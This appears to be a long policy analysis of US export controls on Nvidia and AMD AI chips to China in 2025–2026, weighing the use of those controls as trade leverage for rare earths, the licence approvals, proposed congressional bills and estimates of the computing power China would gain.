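The immediate diplomatic damage was still small. When the US announced the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, China answered within ten days with its broadest rare earth controls yet. This time the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the announcement, and the leaders were friendly. China was hosting the APEC summit and had little to gain from a public fight that week. The exemptions and the 90-day period also softened the rule's first effects.

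The full consequences of the rule depend on the talks over extending the truce. China could ask the US to withdraw the rule, raise the threshold or issue licences generously, and could slow its mineral exports until it gets an answer. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new restrictions as one of several tests of the improved relationship, along with an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington.

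Under the rule, five countries that had not broken any agreement with the United States now need its permission for chips that their data centres could previously import freely. Their governments may take this as a warning about relying on American suppliers, much as Chinese officials did after the H20 ban.

### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, AsiaOne reported.

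The unsold stock in Hong Kong is the simplest explanation. If Nvidia had sent more H200s, it would have paid the 25% tariff on them and tied up its money in chips it could not deliver to the mainland.

Politics in Washington could also have been the reason. Nvidia was under intense scrutiny after Huang's resignation, and further sales to China would have attracted more. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). He may have meant the US or the Chinese government, since both were restricting Nvidia's sales on security grounds.

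Kress announced the halt one day after the new rule and five days after Huang resigned, but she did not say when shipments had ended. They could have stopped before the scandal began, so the timing of her announcement does not show what caused the halt. The rule is an unlikely cause because it changed the terms for rented computing power, not for licensed H200 sales to mainland China.

As far as the public record shows, the policy that allowed the sales was still in force, and Nvidia could resume them under any licence that remained valid, so the halt was not clearly a withdrawal of access by the US government. Washington did not have to justify the halt to China, and China had little reason to complain, because its own limits had left most of the chips in storage.

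AsiaOne wrote that the halt raised doubts about "a special licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing". Neither government has published such an agreement. The known negotiations over the licence terms were between the US government and Nvidia, which passed on comments from Chinese companies.

### The licences that Congress made public

On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records of the licences that BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act lets a committee chairman release such information, which the government normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls his release the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

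Companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approved total combines Nvidia's chips with AMD's equivalents, so it doesn't show that BIS exceeded the January rule's cap, which CNAS had put at 850,000 for the H200 alone.

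At least four of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | Less than 1% |
| All four | 272,000 | 31% |

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the combined share "astonishing" and asked whether Commerce had carried out any serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). He said the chips had been shipped to these companies, but the records show only that the sales were approved. Tencent had reportedly received only about 10,000 H200s, less than 7% of the chips BIS had approved for it.

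Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences. That does not excuse the largest approval, Tencent's, because the company was already on the list when the January rule came out. The list does not ban exports, so BIS could lawfully approve a sale if it accepted the exporter's assurance that the chips were not for military use. Even so, the Commerce Department was licensing large sales to a company that the Pentagon had publicly linked to the Chinese armed forces.

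The committee also says Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help supply its Chinese customers. Nvidia replied that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. The Commerce Department defended its decisions by citing the security requirements in the January rule.

The licence records help show what US officials offered, which is one of the hardest things to find out when judging these deals. BIS had made a large, specific offer to Chinese companies by the end of May, the month of the Beijing summit. But the records cover goods and buyers, so they would not show whether the Chinese government had promised anything in return.

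About 600,000 H200s are reportedly already in Hong Kong, so revoking the licences now would undo little. BIS could still refuse new applications, including those for the roughly 2.5 million chips that companies had requested but not received.

### Bills to limit the president's discretion

Members of both parties have proposed laws to restrict the administration's freedom to grant or refuse licences, in different ways.

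The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would forbid exports of controlled AI chips that lack a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The bill mainly targets smuggling. A president could still allow H200 sales to China, or offer them in a negotiation, as long as the chips had location verification.

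The AI OVERWATCH Act, Mast's bill, which his committee approved in January 2026, would treat sales of advanced chips to China more like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before issuing a licence, and Congress would have 30 days to block it. This would force the administration to explain a sale before the chips left, whereas Mast had to publish the records months afterwards. But the president could veto a resolution blocking a sale, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

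Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act days before Trump announced the H200 decision. For 30 months, it would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for chips more powerful than those China could already buy. Of the three bills, only this one would entirely prevent the administration from offering the H200 or Blackwell in negotiations with China during that period.

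In early December 2026 the decision still belonged to the administration, and members of Congress were debating chip provisions for the defence bill. Because Congress passes that bill every year, it is a good way to enact measures that might not get a vote on their own. But congressional leaders can remove such measures in the final negotiations, as they did in December 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Supporters would also need either Trump's signature on a bill that limits his own power or enough votes to override his veto.

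## Arguments for and against using export controls as trade leverage

The main defenders of using export controls as leverage are the officials who have done it. The critics include Republicans, Democrats and several think tanks, and they have the stronger case on AI chips. But they overstate some of their claims, and their estimates of what China would gain from the H200 depend heavily on what they compare it with.

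### Using the lever

Howard Lutnick gave the simplest defence of using export controls as leverage on CNBC the day after the London talks of June 2025. He said China had played its rare earth magnet "card", so the US had to play one too and show it was "strong enough to annoy you back equally" (TTNews, *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report). A control that the US will never relax may slow China down, but it gives China no reason to release goods it is withholding. The London talks are the best evidence for Lutnick's view, because China agreed to resume licensing magnets within weeks of new US restrictions on chip design software, ethane and aircraft engines.

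Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS, a former National Security Council official, had no strong view on whether those particular controls mattered for security, but he objected that the US had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and warned that China and others would keep pushing. The US also lost some freedom to act. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, after the Busan summit officials effectively paused every export control action that could affect China, because controls had become part of the bargain.

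Some of the damage outlasted the restrictions. When the US cut off chip design software, China moved funding to its own software companies, and CSIS reports that the urgency remained after the US relented a few weeks later. Licensing delays also hurt American exporters. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 56% said their licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, and 54% said they had lost business because of delays. The survey does not show how much bargaining contributed to the delays, and BIS was also short of staff.

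### Whether rare earths left the US any choice

Lutnick's argument is stronger because China was withholding rare earths, and American manufacturers had begun shutting down operations without them, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. More tariffs were unlikely to help, since China had imposed its April controls in response to tariffs. Scott Bessent, who later admitted using the H20 as a negotiating chip, quickly needed something that China wanted.

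Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wants both governments to hold back from economic coercion, but he accepts that the US is vulnerable. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, he dismisses the idea that the US can end its dependence on Chinese rare earths quickly and painlessly.

But the US can need leverage without having to trade AI chips. It won China's promise in London while Kevin Hassett was publicly ruling out concessions on the H20. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, also argues that American semiconductor controls will outlast China's leverage from rare earths. If he is right, trading away the controls for rare earths would give up a lasting advantage to solve a temporary problem. China's share of refining fell in 2025, but at that pace the problem will last for many years.

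### Selling the older chip

In July 2025, Lutnick said that the H20 had fallen to fourth-best, so China could buy it if relations were going well (Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick China Export Controls on Table in Stockholm* (2025)). Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self sufficiency Plan* similarly argues that the US would keep a substantial lead if China could buy the H200, because the Blackwell B200 has nearly three times the throughput.

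Rhodium Group, a research firm, calls this approach a "sliding scale", in which the limit on sales to China rises as American chips improve. The Biden administration had frozen the limit at roughly the level of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, so that the gap between the best American chips and those China could buy would grow every year.

The sliding scale works only if officials also limit quantity, because buyers can join weaker chips into powerful clusters. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips in December 2025. Developers had typically trained leading models on a generation of chips for about four years, and IFP expected Hoppers to remain useful for this throughout 2026. The H200, a Hopper chip, will become safer to sell as it ages, but it was far from obsolete when Trump approved its sale. Jon Finer, a former deputy national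 security adviser under President Biden, told a House hearing that the approval could set a "dangerous precedent" for more advanced chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

American buyers may also lose chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) found little public evidence that selling existing H200s would hurt them, since recorded sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025. Making new H200s could hurt them, because the H200 uses the same stacks of scarce high-bandwidth memory as the B200. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s could make 75,000 B200s, with 1.7 times the total processing power of the H200s. The calculation assumes that memory makers cannot increase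 supply.

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing for CSIS, replies that there is no trade-off with Nvidia's newest chip, the Vera Rubin, because it uses a different manufacturing process, packaging and memory. This does not address IFP's point about the B200. IFP also cites a report that Nvidia moved H200 production capacity to the Vera Rubin in March 2026, a shift Howell says is impractical.

The loss was probably small, however. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March. At IFP's ratio, making them could have delayed around 190,000 B200s, about 3% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI, a research group, expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

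### Keeping China on American technology

Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them, whereas developers who have to use Huawei's chips help improve Huawei's products and make them easier to sell abroad.

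*China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* (Cao and Ji) points out that Huang described a version of this as "a horrible outcome" for the US six days before DeepSeek announced that it was moving to Huawei's chips. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, adds that American chipmakers need foreign revenue to pay for their next products. That may be true of smaller companies, but it is hard to apply to Nvidia, which doubled its revenue in a year while getting about 2% of it from China.

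Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, calls the dependence argument "pure fantasy". In his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said that China imports technology "to catch up better" and then to run alongside its rivals or overtake them.

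China spent heavily on its own chip industry during years when Nvidia could sell it advanced chips, which supports Pottinger's argument. He puts the spending at an estimated $145 billion since 2014, plus nearly $70 billion announced in December 2025. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, gives a much higher estimate. Just Security reports it as the equivalent of the $52.7 billion US CHIPS Act in almost every year since 2014, which would total close to $600 billion.

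The dependence argument also conflicts with using chips as leverage. A licence gives the US leverage only if the US might revoke it, but Chinese companies won't build their systems around Nvidia unless they expect the supply to continue. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues that Chinese officials concluded from the H20 that they couldn't count on that supply. Brookings declared the market lost in June, two months before the first sizeable deliveries, but Nvidia's halt in November made its explanation more convincing.

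### Whether bans or sales did more for Chinese chipmakers

Howell and ITIF say that American restrictions sped up China's efforts to replace Nvidia. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, disagrees in *AI and the American Dream* (2026). He points out that China came to lead in batteries, solar panels and drones without comparable American controls, and concludes that selling chips would subsidise China's efforts rather than prevent them.

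Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely in 2024, and Brookings puts its Chinese revenue from the chip that year at $12–15 billion. These sales gave Chinese companies an alternative to Huawei, but Huawei kept developing its own processors and the Chinese government kept subsidising them. This is some evidence that legal sales do not persuade the government to give up on domestic chips.

The restrictions had a clearer effect on demand, because they helped push Nvidia out of the Chinese market. The research firm TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would have about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. American policy was only partly responsible, because China was also limiting imports.

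Huawei cannot make more chips for a bigger market if it lacks enough memory or modern manufacturing equipment, and US controls on both hold back its production. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends Huawei customers it may be unable to supply. IFP therefore expects H200s to add to China's computing power rather than displace Chinese chips. Chinese officials can also require companies to buy domestic processors, whatever the US sells.

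Export bans probably did more than sales to speed up China's development of domestic substitutes, but sales would have done little to slow it. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China’s local production push* (2026) similarly argues that China accelerated its efforts after the first restrictions in 2019 and that H200 exports are unlikely to deter it. The effect of large H200 sales remains untested because China admitted so few of the chips.

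### Whether a security rule can have a price

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". He argued that advanced AI would give military and intelligence advantages that the US should never surrender to a competitor. In a letter to Lutnick reported by The Hill, Democratic Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks said that using controls as a bargaining chip could erode the controls' credibility. They also said they no longer had confidence in the government's process for setting controls.

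If officials say that a chip is too dangerous to sell and then allow its sale in exchange for magnets, other governments may doubt that it was dangerous, and companies may doubt the next warning. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* adds to concerns about the process, citing three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressured staff to speed up H200 approvals.

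CSIS goes too far in saying that officials never treated export controls as bargaining chips in the past. In 2018, while working on a trade deal, Trump lifted a ban on American sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE at Xi's personal request. China had seen the 2022 chip controls as economic coercion, so the US had little credibility with China to lose.

A supporter of bargaining could add that governments have long negotiated over security, as in treaties limiting nuclear weapons. But in those treaties each side limits its own weapons in return for limits on the other's. Trading chips for soybeans does not exchange one security limit for another. Trading chips for magnets is a less clear case, because missiles and fighter aircraft need magnets.

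### What China learned

The talks lend some support to Zongyuan Zoe Liu's warning that China would learn to expect American retreats. *US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved*, a Reuters report in Pakistan Today, says Chinese negotiators in London appeared to link magnets for military use to American limits on the most advanced AI chips. They were asking for a larger concession before the US had even released the H20. Rhodium Group saw the H20 reversal a month later as an implicit acknowledgement that China's pressure had worked. Feith makes the same complaint about the Affiliates Rule, which the US shelved after China threatened to retaliate.

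However, China already knew how to restrict exports before the chip trades. In 2020 it passed an export control law modelled on the American system, and in April 2025 it restricted rare earth exports, before the US had offered any chips in return. It later learned how much the US would give to end the restrictions.

China has since put similar pressure on Japan, an American ally, by introducing targeted export controls in January 2026. CSIS says that shipments of the controlled products fell 43% over the first two months, and rare earth shipments fell 78%. CSIS argues that undisciplined American use of export controls gives China an excuse to do the same. The controls on Japan are weak evidence that China is copying the United States, because China reportedly withheld rare earths from Japan as early as 2010.

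The November 2026 rule on rented computing power is evidence against the idea that American concessions can only grow. The US tightened its controls while it still wanted more rare earths, and the Shenzhen summit went ahead.

### The Netherlands and Japan

American chip controls depend on other countries because American companies don't make some of the most important chipmaking tools. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the smallest circuits, and Japanese companies also make essential equipment. The Netherlands and Japan give up export revenue by restricting sales to China.

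Allied governments have less reason to accept the cost of export controls if they think the US might drop its own for a trade deal. CSIS says that allies worry about being left "holding the bag". In *Nvidia and AMD's 'special treatment' from Trump* (Gordon, 2025), Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, says that reluctant governments either refuse to join such controls or make little effort to enforce them. Mario Morales of IDC goes further in the same article, predicting that some countries will break with American policy.

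Chris Miller told Gordon that all the parties would hesitate to disrupt the coalition because the results would be so uncertain. Miller's opinion article for The Washington Post, *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* (2025), argues against letting China have H200s.

Miller's doubt about a collapse looks right so far. Pottinger and Feith both complained in 2026 that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell and service equipment in China in ways that American ones could not, but neither named a control the two governments had dropped because of the chip sales. Triolo says that Dutch and Japanese officials had already resisted close alignment under Biden, so American bargaining cannot be the main cause of their reluctance. The US also has ways to compel them. It claimed authority over some of ASML's equipment, on the grounds that it was made using American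 technology, until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

The harm is more likely to appear when the US next asks for help. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), from the European Union's security think tank, EUISS, urges Europe to use its legal powers against Chinese coercion but avoid becoming more dependent on the US. A government that takes this advice will want more proof that an American request is about security.

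### How far Chinese production falls short

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint, so Epoch worked out how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Huawei chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory |
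| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Mostly Chinese high-bandwidth memory, some smuggled |

Epoch then converts the chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. The measure ignores software, and including it would probably make Huawei look worse.

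In December 2025, Chris McGuire used a simpler method in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, multiplying the chip performance in each company's published plans by an assumed number of chips. He expected Huawei to make one million chips in 2026, or two million in a deliberately generous case. In both cases, Huawei's total computing power was at most about 4% of Nvidia's that year.

Epoch's later figures suggest that supporters of sales were partly right about Huawei. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches McGuire's generous case and is twice the highest public projection he cited. But Epoch's figure for 2026, 1.5 million chips of all types, is well below the "few million" 910Cs that the White House reportedly expected, and Nvidia's output has also grown.

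### How much computing power the H200s would add

The estimates below differ in the number of H200s they assume and in how they measure China's own supply. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* and IFP both assume that Nvidia sells roughly as many chips as the January rule allows. The last two rows combine Epoch's figures with the 879,868 chips BIS had approved by May 2026. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so each H200 counts as one H100, though some of the approved chips were AMD's.

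| Estimate | Chips sold | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Up to 1 million | What China could make in 2026 | About four times as much |
| IAPS | 890,000 | China's projected total for 2026 | An increase of over 250% |
| McGuire | 3 million | What China could make in a year | More than it could make until 2028 or 2029 |
| Approved licences | 880,000 | Huawei's 2026 output, from Epoch | About the same amount again |
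| Approved licences | 880,000 | All computing power in China at the end of 2025 | An increase of about 44% |

IFP's and Epoch's figures differ largely because Epoch counts Huawei chips that use foreign or lower-bandwidth memory. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch thinks its output could be around 1% of Nvidia's, or the equivalent of about 230,000 H100s. The approved chips would then provide nearly four times as much computing power, which is close to IFP's result.

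The 44% figure is lower because it compares the sales with all the computing power China already has. It relies on an estimate cited by Feith that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power. That implies a total equivalent to about two million H100s. The 44% figure is very uncertain because the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

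McGuire's figure of three million was reasonable to consider before the January rule, but it is now far too high because the rule capped sales at around a third of that. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would let DeepSeek match Colossus 2, a giant data centre owned by the American company xAI, as it stood in March 2026. DeepSeek is unlikely to get that many, because the largest known approval for one buyer was little more than half that number.

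The critics' estimates are a fair guide to what the US was prepared to allow, but China has received much less than any of them assume. The 70,000 to 100,000 H200s that Nvidia probably sold equal about a tenth of Huawei's output for the year. If China also used the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the gain would rise to more than three-quarters of that output.

### Military use

Pottinger told the House committee that H200s would help China with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, drones and surveillance, among other things. At the same hearing, Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called American leadership in AI "key to America's national security". Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the administration would choose safe customers and pointed to a smuggling network that had handled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule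 that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)).

The administration answers that the January rule forbids military users. But even if officials could enforce this, China's armed forces could benefit from an H200 in a commercial data centre by using the model a company trained on it. IAPS cites dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models.

None of this shows how much stronger the Chinese military would become, and Pottinger lists possible uses without estimating their effects. The military has other sources of computing power, including smuggled Nvidia chips and Huawei chips, and Brookings cites Triolo's view that it can meet its needs with domestic chips. Large H200 sales would probably matter most for training leading commercial models, which takes far more chips than most military applications.

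### Positions in between

**Trading only controls imposed as leverage.** Bloomberg reported that some China hawks were relieved in June 2025 that the US had offered to lift its recent restrictions on products such as ethane but had kept its chip controls. This approach protects the most important rules. But US law limits export controls to security and certain foreign policy aims, so officials have to claim a security reason for a measure they intend to drop, which makes their real warnings less believable. For example, the Commerce Department told one company that ethane could serve China's policy of turning civilian technology to military ends, but CSIS sees no clear security relevance in ethane.

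The US could trade export controls only for comparable controls, on the model of the Busan truce, in which the US suspended its Affiliates Rule and China suspended its October rare earth rules. Either government can reinstate its rule if the other breaks the deal, whereas the US cannot recover H200 chips once they have been shipped to China. Feith objects that the Affiliates Rule was a real security measure, and that blacklisted companies can buy through their subsidiaries while it is suspended. Even so, this kind of bargaining is the easiest to defend, because the US temporarily lifts a restriction in return for relief from a similar one.

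The United States and China could agree on limits to export controls in general. CSIS proposes that they discuss standards for adding products and companies to their control lists, checking buyers and applying rules in other countries. Triolo also wants mutual restraint and calls "escalate to de-escalate" a dead end. The dispute over whether the November rule broke the truce shows how hard it would be to agree on limits.

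**Allowing sales under conditions.** The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the January rule as a move from strict exclusion to "managed access". Officials would decide which chips are safe enough to sell and supervise their use, without asking China for anything in return. In principle, this keeps trade talks out of security decisions, but it depends on checks inside China that IAPS considers close to impossible.

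### Who changed their minds after November 2026

Bessent's position changed the most. In 2025 he said that the H20 raised no national security concerns, but by November 2026 he was pushing for tighter rules. On 22 November he said on CBS that he wanted to know who at Nvidia knew of possible breaches of export rules, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). But he did not renounce bargaining, and the new rule could give him something to offer China before the truce expires in January.

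Huang does not appear to have changed his mind. While he was away, Nvidia stopped its Chinese shipments and set up a board committee on export controls, but a week after his return he still spoke warmly to House members about competing in China. Lutnick's department resisted the November rule before putting it into force, so its compliance is weak evidence of what Lutnick now believes.

McGuire and Meeks both renewed their objections in November or December. Kate Koren, who had co-written CSIS's case against bargaining with export controls, thought the reports about Huang had weakened the argument for selling chips to China.

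Chinese experts quoted by Global Times, a state newspaper, said American officials had wanted tighter controls long before Huang resigned and used the controversy as a pretext. The earlier dispute inside the administration supports their account of the timing.
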